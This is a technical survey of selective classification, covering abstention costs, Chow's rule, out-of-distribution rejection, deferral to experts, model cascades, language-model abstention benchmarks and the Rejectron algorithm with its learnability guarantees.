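Whether abstaining was a mistake also depends on which model would otherwise have answered. An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the answerable queries, even though the true values all lie between −1 and 1, so abstaining was the right decision for those networks. With the formula, abstaining would have discarded correct answers to more than half of the distant queries.

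## The cost of abstaining, falling back or handing the input over

Whether a system should abstain depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with an error. Suppose 1,000 inputs include 200 outsiders. The main classifier mislabels 5% of the 800 insiders (40 errors), and a fallback classifier mislabels 30% of the outsiders (60 errors). Using the fallback on every outsider gives 100 errors at full coverage, while abstaining on all of them gives 40 errors at 80% coverage. If each error adds a loss of 1 and each refusal adds a loss of $c$, the total loss is 100 with the fallback and $40 + 200c$ with abstention. Abstaining is therefore better when $c$ is below 0.3, the fallback's error rate on outsiders. The insiders don't affect this threshold, because both options treat them the same way.

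The 30% is an estimate. If it comes from 200 test outsiders, the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 37%. If the refusal cost is also in that range, the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether refusing is better.

### False alarms, and a person who can help

Real detectors also flag some insiders. Suppose the detector flags all 200 outsiders and 80 insiders, and both classifiers would mislabel 5% of those 80. Abstaining on all 280 flagged inputs now leaves 36 errors, and the break-even cost falls from 0.3 to 0.23 because the 80 extra refusals prevent only four errors. If the flagged insiders were harder than average and accounted for 16 of the 40 insider errors, the break-even cost would be 0.27.

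We now add a person who costs $h$ per input and mislabels 10% of the outsiders and 5% of the flagged insiders. The table gives the total cost with $c = 0.25$ and $h = 0.12$.

| What happens to flagged inputs | Only outsiders flagged | 80 insiders flagged too |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback labels them | 100 | 100 |
| The system abstains | 40 + 200c = 90 | 36 + 280c = 106 |
| The person labels them | 60 + 200h = 84 | 60 + 280h = 93.6 |

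The false alarms make abstaining the most costly option. Handing inputs to a person still costs the least, but it is now worth choosing over the fallback only if it costs at most 0.14 per input, down from 0.2.

The fallback's error rate may also differ widely between outsiders, which an average doesn't show. Suppose it mislabels 10% of 100 easy outsiders, like the point 14 in the earlier example, and 50% of 100 hard ones, like the point 6. If the detector flags only outsiders, using the fallback on the easy ones and abstaining on the hard ones costs 40 + 10 + 25 = 75, less than any option in the table. Making this choice separately for every input leads to Chow's rule.

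### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957, according to the history in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the most likely label for input $x$. Giving that label costs $1 - p(x)$ on average and refusing costs $c$, so labelling is at least as cheap when

$$p(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

The decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each input minimises the expected total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses this argument to prove, for general losses, that it is optimal to refuse when the expected loss of the label is at least $c$.

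If the penalty is 0.2 for a refusal and 1 for an error, the system should answer when $p(x)$ is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether $p(x)$ is 0.88 or 0.96, so a classifier can follow the rule without estimating every probability exactly. With two classes, $p(x)$ is never below 0.5, so refusing is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half that of an error.

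Many users cannot say how bad a refusal is compared with an error, for instance because errors harm patients while refusals take up staff time. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and get as much coverage as possible, or set a minimum coverage and get the lowest selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as a fixed penalty for refusing. The system answers when the expected loss is below a threshold and refuses when it is above, and only the threshold differs between the versions. If many inputs have exactly the threshold loss, the system may have to answer a random share of them to meet its target.

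### The risk–coverage curve

Lowering the threshold on $p(x)$ raises coverage and usually selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows every trade-off available with a given classifier and confidence score.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier's risk-coverage curve with the best one possible at the same accuracy. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, a perfect confidence score would rank those 900 first. Selective risk would then be zero up to 90% coverage, 5.3% at 95% and 10% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between this ideal and a real curve to labels that are partly random, a classifier too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks inputs badly, small samples, and a remainder that includes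 changes in the data.

Their analysis also explains why recalibrating confidence often does little to improve the curve. A correction that turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.9 into 0.8 leaves the inputs in the same order, so the curve stays the same. With more than two classes, dividing the scores by a temperature can change the order somewhat. A better curve requires a score that ranks inputs differently. Recalibration still helps someone who applies Chow's rule with a known $c$ to choose a point on the curve, because comparing a score with $1 - c$ makes sense only if the score is a sound probability.

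Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which gives heavy weight to errors at high confidence. If the most confident answer among 1,000 is wrong and the next 99 are right, selective risk is 100% after one answer, 10% after ten and 1% after a hundred. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes counting wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including refused ones. By that measure, the single error contributes 0.1% at every point on the curve.

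### When the probabilities have no basis

Chow's rule assumes that $p(x)$ is correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities contained large errors. For an input far from the data, even the size of the error may be unknown. In the earlier example with the narrow version of class B, LDA and QDA assign the point 14 to different classes, each with near certainty. Chow's rule would therefore accept either label, even if the penalty for refusing were a millionth of the penalty for an error.

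*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that Chow's rule can also fail when a classifier has learned its own classes perfectly. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs might receive a blurred photograph that is a horse with probability 90%, a cat with 9% and a dog with 1%. It divides all the probability between cat and dog, so it reports a cat with 90% confidence. For a second photograph, which is certainly not a horse and is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, it reports 50%. With $c = 0.2$, the rule rejects the second photograph, as it should, but labels the first one a cat. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects the probable horse also rejects genuine cats with the same reported confidence.

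Sometimes no threshold gives an acceptable error rate. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested small language models on decisions that differed from their training data. On two test sets, Banking77 and Twitter-Fin, one model was wrong 30–60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident about. Under such shifts, abstention rules designed to keep selective risk below 10% exceeded that limit in three to six of 27 tests.

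### Charging separately for foreign inputs

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends Chow's approach to a mixture of genuine and foreign inputs. It assigns the ordinary loss to labelling errors on genuine inputs, a loss of $\varepsilon_1$ to rejecting a genuine input, $\varepsilon_2$ to labelling a foreign input, and a smaller $\varepsilon_3$ to rejecting a foreign input.

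Let $\pi$ be the share of foreign inputs, let $p_I$ and $p_O$ be the densities of genuine and foreign inputs, and let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the best label if $x$ is genuine. At $x$, the two possible actions have costs proportional to

$$\text{label: } (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad \text{reject: } (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3.$$

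Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ shows that labelling is at least as cheap when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} \le \varepsilon_1.$$

The optimal rule therefore adds the risk of an ordinary error to a weighted density ratio. Suppose 10% of inputs are foreign, a false rejection costs 0.2, labelling a foreign input costs 1 and rejecting it costs nothing. If the classifier's error risk on an input is 5%, the system should label it when the foreign density is at most 1.35 times the genuine density. If the error risk is 15%, the limit falls to 0.45 times.

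Without foreign inputs, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. Outside the support of the genuine inputs, the ratio is infinite, so the system should always reject.

If every refusal has a loss of $c$ and labelling a foreign input has a loss of 1, the new rule refuses exactly when the probability of a wrong label exceeds $c$, where this probability includes the chance that the input is foreign. Chow's reasoning was therefore sound in the horse example, and the failure came from using a probability that left out horses.

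Franc and colleagues illustrate why the rule needs both the error risk and the density ratio with a one-dimensional example in which the foreign inputs lie close to the centre of a known class. The system had to accept at least 70% of genuine inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. A rule based only on the error risk could not meet both requirements, because the classifier is confident where the foreign inputs lie. A rule based only on the density ratio met them with a selective risk of 15.7% on genuine inputs, and the best weighted sum of the two terms reduced this to 13.3%.

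### What happens when the density ratio is unknown

The experimenters knew both densities in that example, but in practice nobody knows $p_O$, so a system has to replace the ratio with a detection score or estimate it from examples. Narasimhan and colleagues, who derive the same form of rule for a system that can refuse only a limited number of inputs, tried both. The table shows their results with two detection scores, one based on the overall size of a network's features and the other on how far the features depart from the directions common in training. The results are areas under a risk–coverage curve, so lower is better. Half the test inputs were foreign, and accepting one of these was penalized three times as heavily as misclassifying a genuine input.

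| Score | CIFAR-100 network, house numbers | CIFAR-100 network, textures | ImageNet network, faces | ImageNet network, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| Confidence and feature size | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.270 |
| Confidence and unusual directions | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.145 | 0.252 |

Adding feature size improved results on all five out-of-distribution datasets with the CIFAR-100 network, but worsened them on all eight with the ImageNet network. So a rule of the optimal form can do worse than confidence alone if its second component approximates the density ratio poorly.

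A good estimate of the ratio makes a large difference. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, trained a model to tell genuine images from an unlabelled mixture that was half foreign, and calculated the density ratio from its output. They measured the average of selective risk and the share of foreign inputs accepted, across all levels of coverage of genuine inputs. On images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes, this average was 17.5% for confidence alone, 14.3% for the estimated ratio alone and 6.4% for the two together. Combining confidence with an existing detection score gave 17.0% at best. The comparison favours the estimated ratio, because the foreign images in the training mixture came from the same collection as those in the test. Like BCOPS, the method needs foreign inputs for training, and Franc and colleagues prove that genuine inputs alone are not enough without further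 assumptions.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, set separate thresholds for confidence and a detection score, and accept an input only if it passes both. In tests with CIFAR-100, the best detection score reduced their main measure of risk by about 15% for foreign images very different from the training data, but only by about 3% for similar ones. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule, used with feature size, did no better than confidence alone in these tests.

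The researchers chose the thresholds for these figures on the test data, so two thresholds could never look worse than one, because setting one low enough switches it off. In a more informative experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using small colour photographs as the foreign inputs, then tested with handwritten digits instead. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are correctly labelled with the share of genuine inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Confidence alone scored 24.4%, the detection score alone 24.9% and both together 26.0%. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the two together would have scored 31.9%. Choosing thresholds on the wrong foreign inputs therefore lost 5.9 percentage points, more than adding the second score gained.

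### Learning to defer

A rule for handing inputs to a person should take account of what the person gets right. Chow's rule treats every refusal as equally expensive, but a handover is worth more on an input that the person can label. If the person is right on input $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and charges $h$, handing the input over is cheaper when

$$q(x) - h > p(x).$$

Learning to defer means training the classifier together with a rule for handing inputs over to an expert. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes the usual objective, which counts the classifier's errors on the inputs it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the correct labels.

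Joint training can help because a classifier with limited capacity doesn't have to label every input well. Suppose that of 100 inputs, 60 belong to one group and 40 to another, and a simple classifier can learn to label only one group correctly. A person labels the larger group perfectly but gets only half of the smaller one right. If the classifier is trained alone, it learns the larger group, and the person makes 20 errors on the smaller one. If it is trained jointly, it learns the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the person, so there are no errors. The person has to label 20 more inputs, so joint training is better as long as avoiding an error is worth an extra handover.

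*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives a worst-case bound on how much performance can suffer when a designer trains the classifier before the handover rule. An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that performance can also suffer outside contrived cases.

As with the DD-classifier, the number of errors is hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replace it with a smooth loss in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. The network has one output per class and one more for handing the input over. Training raises the output for the correct class on every example, and also raises the handover output when the expert was right. Minimising this loss over all possible functions gives the optimal rule. This guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the training data, so it doesn't cover foreign inputs.

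*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested how handover rules respond to changed inputs by adding noise and blur to medical images. For one learned rule, lowering the penalty for a handover sometimes led to fewer handovers, when it should have led to more. In one case, learned deferral consistently handed over images that the classifier had labelled correctly and kept those the classifier had labelled wrongly. A learned handover rule is itself a classifier, so it too can fail outside its training data.

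The person's reliability can change as well. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most earlier methods assume a fixed error rate, although people get tired. Their method estimates the expert's current reliability from recent answers, and it improved handover decisions in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. In the worked example with only outsiders flagged, handing over at $h = 0.12$ costs less than using the fallback as long as the person's error rate on outsiders stays below 18%. An error rate of 10% is below that limit, but fatigue could push it above.

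### Cascades, and models that fail together

A cascade passes inputs from a small model to a larger one that needs more computing. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the standard version, which runs the models in order and returns the answer of the first one whose confidence is high enough. *Gatekeeper* (2025) gives the example of a small model that needs a fifth as much computing as the large one. If the small model passes on 30% of inputs, the cascade uses half as much computing as the large model would alone, because the small model still runs on every input.

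A cascade's accuracy depends on which inputs the small model hands over to the large one. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, the small model is wrong on 20 and the large model on 10, and that the small model hands over 30 inputs, including 15 of those it gets wrong. If the large model's errors are spread evenly, three of them fall among those 30 inputs, and the cascade makes 5 + 3 = 8 errors, fewer than the large model alone. But if eight of the large model's errors fall among them, the cascade makes 5 + 8 = 13 errors, more than the large model alone.

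*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) analyses this using covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. If $D$ is 1 for a handover and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the share of inputs handed over, $E_s$ and $E_l$ mark the errors of the small and large models, and $e_s$ and $e_l$ are their error rates, the cascade's error rate is

$$(1-d)\,e_s + d\,e_l + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_l) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_s).$$

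A good handover rule correlates with the small model's errors but not with the large model's. In the paper's experiments, handover usually had a much smaller covariance with the large model's errors than with the small model's, which favours cascades. The model that worked best as the small model was not especially accurate by itself, but it was better at checking its own answers.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a cheap model to grade answers and passed its less confident verdicts to a large language model. Such a cascade can do better than the large model alone only by keeping verdicts that the cheap model gets right and the large one gets wrong. On most datasets, the best cascade had at most 14 of these. Where the cheap model was most confident, the large model repeated 81% to 93% of its errors, so handing those verdicts over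 would not have corrected most of them.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, so replacing both models in a cascade with better ones may make their errors more alike.

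People may be a more independent check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Neither figure measures how often a person and a model fail on the same question, which probably depends on why the input is difficult. A person can easily recognise a horse when the classifier's training data contained none, but has no advantage on a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

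Tests on corrupted images show two ways a cascade can fail outside its training data. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) tested Gatekeeper's method on images with added noise, blur and similar changes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the large model remained much more accurate than the small one, but the small model no longer handed over the right images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, severe noise reduced the accuracy of both models to below 10%, so even perfect handovers would have achieved little. Better confidence scores could help in the first case, but in the second the cascade would need to abstain or use a different kind of fallback.

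### Language models and questions without an answer

Language models also receive questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The question's wording and subject are ordinary, but more training data would not reveal the weight. A question about an obscure river, by contrast, may be unfamiliar to the model but answerable with more data.

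AbstentionBench contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, rest on false premises or have an unclear intention. Others ask about matters of opinion, events after the model's training or things nobody knows. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a solvable problem. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

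The 20 models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set of known unknowns but on almost none of the unanswerable ones in a medical set. Size made very little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

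Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly reports that larger models and models with more reinforcement learning were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. Training a model specifically to abstain and explain what was missing did help, including on two benchmarks not used in training.

As with classifiers, a single measure of uncertainty is not enough. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that no single signal separated a model's correct answers, its wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Uncertainty about the answer helps to find wrong answers, but finding unanswerable questions requires a different signal. The model may already have that signal, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally, yet often fail to abstain on the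 unsolvable ones.

Unanswerable and unfamiliar questions overlap. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, which no training data can cover. A model's responses to these concepts reliably predicted its responses to rare but real ones, so a model that confidently describes an invented species is also a doubtful source on an obscure real one.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench includes answerable questions because a model could catch every unanswerable one by refusing everything. But the benchmark only classes questions as answerable or unanswerable, so it counts "I don't know" as a mistake on any answerable question, even if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, that refusal is correct whenever the model's chance of being right is below $1 - c$. The value of $c$ also depends on how the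 model refuses. It is much lower when the model asks for the dog's weight, which takes the owner a few seconds, than when a flat refusal sends the owner back to the vet.

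## What can be guaranteed when test inputs may come from anywhere

In the earlier example, class A contains the values 1 to 5 and class B the values 7 to 11. Suppose one rule labels values below 6 as A and all others as B, and a second rule differs only in labelling values above 12 as A. The rules agree on all ten training values but disagree about 14. If the source never produces a value above 12, more training data cannot show which rule is right, because both rules give the same label to every value the source produces.

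### Rules that training data cannot separate

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that this problem can arise with almost any set of candidate rules. With two labels and three different rules, at least two of the rules must agree on any given input. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, some pair of rules therefore agrees on infinitely many of them. A training distribution $P$ that produces only those inputs gives the same training data whichever of the two rules is correct.

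Suppose the two rules disagree on inputs that make up 20% of the test distribution $Q$. Any label for such an input is wrong under one of the rules. A classifier's error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 20%, so one of them is at least 10%.

The out-of-support theorem applies to any class of at least three rules over a countably infinite set of inputs, when $Q$ gives every input positive probability. There is a training distribution and an error level $\epsilon > 0$ such that, for every learner and every sample size, the class contains a rule for which the learner's test error exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at least one half. This training distribution has infinitely many possible inputs, so varied training data alone does not guarantee low test error.

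The full-support theorem gives the opposite result when $P$ can produce every possible input and the class of rules is finite. For every pair of rules that differ, enough training data will then almost certainly include an input on which they disagree, so one sample size works for every rule in the class. That sample may have to be large. If two rules disagree only on inputs with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under $P$, it takes about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing one of those inputs.

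Strong assumptions about the rule that produces the labels can make labels outside the support predictable. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that if an automaton with at most $q$ states produced the labels, the labels of all strings up to length $2q-2$ determine those of all longer strings. With five states, strings of up to eight symbols are enough. But the training set must include all of these short strings. For any class of at least three rules and any number $M$, Yang and colleagues construct a training set of $M$ inputs that leaves two of the rules indistinguishable.

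### Can a detector learn where the support ends?

A system could reject inputs outside the support instead of guessing their labels, but it would have to learn the support's boundary from genuine inputs alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if some method's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable with a given class of rules as the sample grows. The risk must approach that minimum at a guaranteed rate for every allowed combination of genuine and foreign distributions.

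If the distribution of foreign inputs can overlap with the training distribution, detection is generally not learnable. Suppose an input is equally likely under both. A detector should accept it if 10% of all inputs are foreign, and reject it if 90% are. The training data contain no foreign inputs, so they look the same in both cases. The detector therefore has to make the same decision in both, which will be wrong in one of them.

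This leads to a necessary condition. Let $\alpha$ be the share of foreign inputs, and let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ be the risks of rule $h$ on genuine and foreign inputs. Detection is learnable only if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h \big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

The risk of any single rule is linear in $\alpha$, so a detector trained without knowing $\alpha$ can match the best possible risk at every $\alpha$ only if that risk is also linear.

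Detection can remain unlearnable even if the supports do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detectors based on large enough standard neural networks make detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result helps little in practice. One way to succeed with finitely many inputs is to accept only those already seen in training. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this method would reject almost every new photograph.

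Fang and colleagues also consider the case where only finitely many genuine distributions are possible and the feature space is bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each genuine distribution, a single rule can be nearly optimal on genuine inputs and on every allowed kind of foreign input at once. Genuine data cannot confirm this condition, because it depends on the foreign inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for detectors measured by AUROC, which needs no threshold.

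Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive conclusions by relaxing the definition. They also allow methods that determine when they have enough data, even if the amount needed can't be known in advance. The table shows their results.

| What is known about the inputs | Can a detector eventually succeed? | Can the sample size be fixed in advance? |
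|---|---|---|
| Genuine and foreign supports do not overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the genuine support also has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and either density has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | If the genuine support also has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the genuine support is convex | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
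| No overlap, the genuine support is convex and the genuine distribution has a density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. If we assume only that the supports are separate, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. When 10% of inputs are foreign, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

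The method in the second row accepts any input within the known distance of a training point. It never accepts a foreign input, and it wrongly rejects fewer inputs as the training points cover more of the support.

The last row gives a guarantee for the much-criticised rule of rejecting everything outside the convex hull. If the support is convex, the hull of any sample lies inside it, so the rule never accepts a foreign input. If the distribution also has a density, the false rejection rate tends to zero as the sample grows. Without a density, almost all the probability could lie on the edge of the support. For example, if 99% of the probability is spread round a circle and 1% lies inside, the hull of any finite sample captures at most 1% of the probability.

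Even when the distribution has a density, the false rejection rate can fall extremely slowly as training points are added. For points spread evenly over a ball in 50 dimensions, reaching a rate of one half takes about $10^{39}$ training points by the earlier formula.

### PQ learning

These results assume that the learner sees no test inputs in advance. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtains much stronger guarantees by giving the learner unlabelled test inputs as well. In its framework, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and unlabelled examples from the test distribution $Q$. The framework allows any amount of covariate shift, so $P$ and $Q$ can be completely different as long as one rule from a known class gives the correct labels under both.

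The learner returns a classifier that may abstain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must satisfy

$$\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is the share of inputs from $P$ that it rejects and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is the share of inputs from $Q$ that it labels wrongly. The conformal thresholds described earlier limit only false rejections, whereas this limits errors on test inputs too.

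The error rate $\mathrm{err}_Q$ differs from selective risk because it counts rejected inputs in the total. If a classifier rejects 98% of test inputs and gets half of the rest wrong, $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is only 1%, although its selective risk is 50%.

No safe classifier can guarantee few rejections on the test distribution $Q$, because $Q$ may produce only inputs whose labels the training data do not determine, and the classifier would have to reject nearly all of them. But with no limit on rejections, a classifier could avoid every error by rejecting everything. Limiting rejections on $P$, rather than on $Q$, rules this out and still lets the classifier reject unfamiliar inputs.

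Rejections on $Q$ then depend on how far the two distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. It is also the smallest share of draws from $P$ that one would have to change to turn them into draws from $Q$, which explains the inequality. If 90% of test inputs come from $P$ and 10% from elsewhere, the distance is at most 0.1. A classifier that rejects 1% of inputs from $P$ then rejects at most 11% of the test inputs.

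This limit can be far too high. Suppose half the training photographs and all the test photographs were taken at night, and the two sets don't otherwise differ. The distance is 0.5, so the inequality allows the classifier to reject up to 51% of the test photographs. But each night photograph is only twice as likely in the test data as in training, so the classifier can reject at most 2% of the test photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a second inequality that covers such cases.

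### Rejectron

Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs $n$ labelled training inputs, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance $\epsilon$. It works as follows:

1. Fit a rule $h$ from the class to the training labels.
2. Search the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. At the start, all test inputs count as accepted.
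3. If the disagreements make up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and search again.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to label all inputs that remain accepted.

Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds, or at most nine when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Suppose the class contains only threshold rules, which label a value B if it is at or above a threshold and A otherwise. The training data are again 1 to 5 for A and 7 to 11 for B, and the fitted threshold is 6. The ten test values are 2, 3, 4, 5.5, 5.8, 6.2, 8, 10, 14 and 15, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

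Any threshold above 5 and up to 7 fits the training data. A threshold of 5.5 labels 5.5 and 5.8 differently from $h$. These two points make up 20% of the test set, so Rejectron rejects every input from 5.5 up to but not including 6. In the second round, a threshold of 7 labels 6.2 differently from $h$. That point is 10% of the test set, which does not exceed $\epsilon$, so the algorithm stops. It labels 6.2 as B, which may be wrong, but one error in ten is within the tolerance.

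Rejectron also labels 14 and 15 as B, although both are outsiders. Every threshold rule that fits the training data gives them that label, so the label is not in doubt if the correct rule is a threshold rule. A detector would instead reject 14 because it is far from the data.

The result changes if the class also contains rules that label a single interval as B and everything else as A. The rule "B from 5.5 to 12" fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ about 5.5, 5.8, 14 and 15. Rejectron then rejects all four in one round, along with any other input above 12.

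### Why the method works, and how much data it needs

The correct rule is in the class and agrees with every training label, so the search always includes it. If the accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, the search would find the correct rule or one that disagrees with $h$ even more. The search therefore cannot stop until those errors make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test set.

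Rejectron also never rejects a training input. A region that contains none of the $n$ training inputs probably has low probability under $P$. This reasoning could fail if the algorithm could choose among arbitrarily complicated regions, so the guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For the threshold rules $d$ is 1, and for intervals it is 2.

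With the tolerance set to

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$. The table gives these limits for $\delta = 0.05$.

| VC dimension | Training inputs, and as many test inputs | Limit on errors | Limit on rejections |
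|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 18.7% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 68% | 34% |

These are worst-case limits, so actual results may be much better. But the limit in the last row is almost useless, and large neural networks usually have VC dimensions far above 1,000.

A better algorithm could not improve the overall rate by much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes of rules, errors and rejections together must be at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. When there is no shift and the class contains a correct rule, the error falls roughly as $d/n$. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as much data under an arbitrary shift, and about twice as much without one.

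### Test inputs chosen by an adversary

The argument about errors does not depend on where the test inputs come from. An adversary may know the training data, the correct rule, $h$ and the algorithm's code, and may replace any or all of the test inputs. Rejectron still misclassifies at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, because it receives the adversary's inputs before it selects which ones to reject.

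A method that fixes its rejection region before seeing the test inputs has no such protection. Suppose a spammer finds one banned image that the classifier $h$ accepts and labels as harmless, then submits thousands of near copies. Each copy may look ordinary by itself, but Rejectron examines the test set as a whole, and the copies make up a large share of it. The correct rule disagrees with $h$ on all of them, so Rejectron's search will lead it to reject most of them.

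The adversary also cannot cause many false rejections. With high probability, the genuine inputs that it left unchanged but Rejectron rejects make up only a small share of the test set. This limit holds simultaneously for every region the algorithm could reject, so choosing the test set cleverly does not help the adversary.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified method on handwritten letters. It trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then rejects the inputs that look most like test inputs. The method had low error and rejection rates when half the test images were slightly altered copies of a few letters that the original letter classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, mislabelled the copies. But when half the test images were capital letters instead, SelectiveNet had an error rate of only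 0.8% on the images it accepted.

### The cost of the search

Rejectron's search is itself a learning problem. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset in which each accepted test input has the opposite of $h$'s label and each training input appears $n+1$ times with $h$'s label. It then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on this dataset. Because of the copies, disagreeing with $h$ on a single training input adds more errors than any number of disagreements on the test inputs could remove. Usually no rule fits all these labels, and finding the rule with the fewest errors can be very hard even for simple classes.

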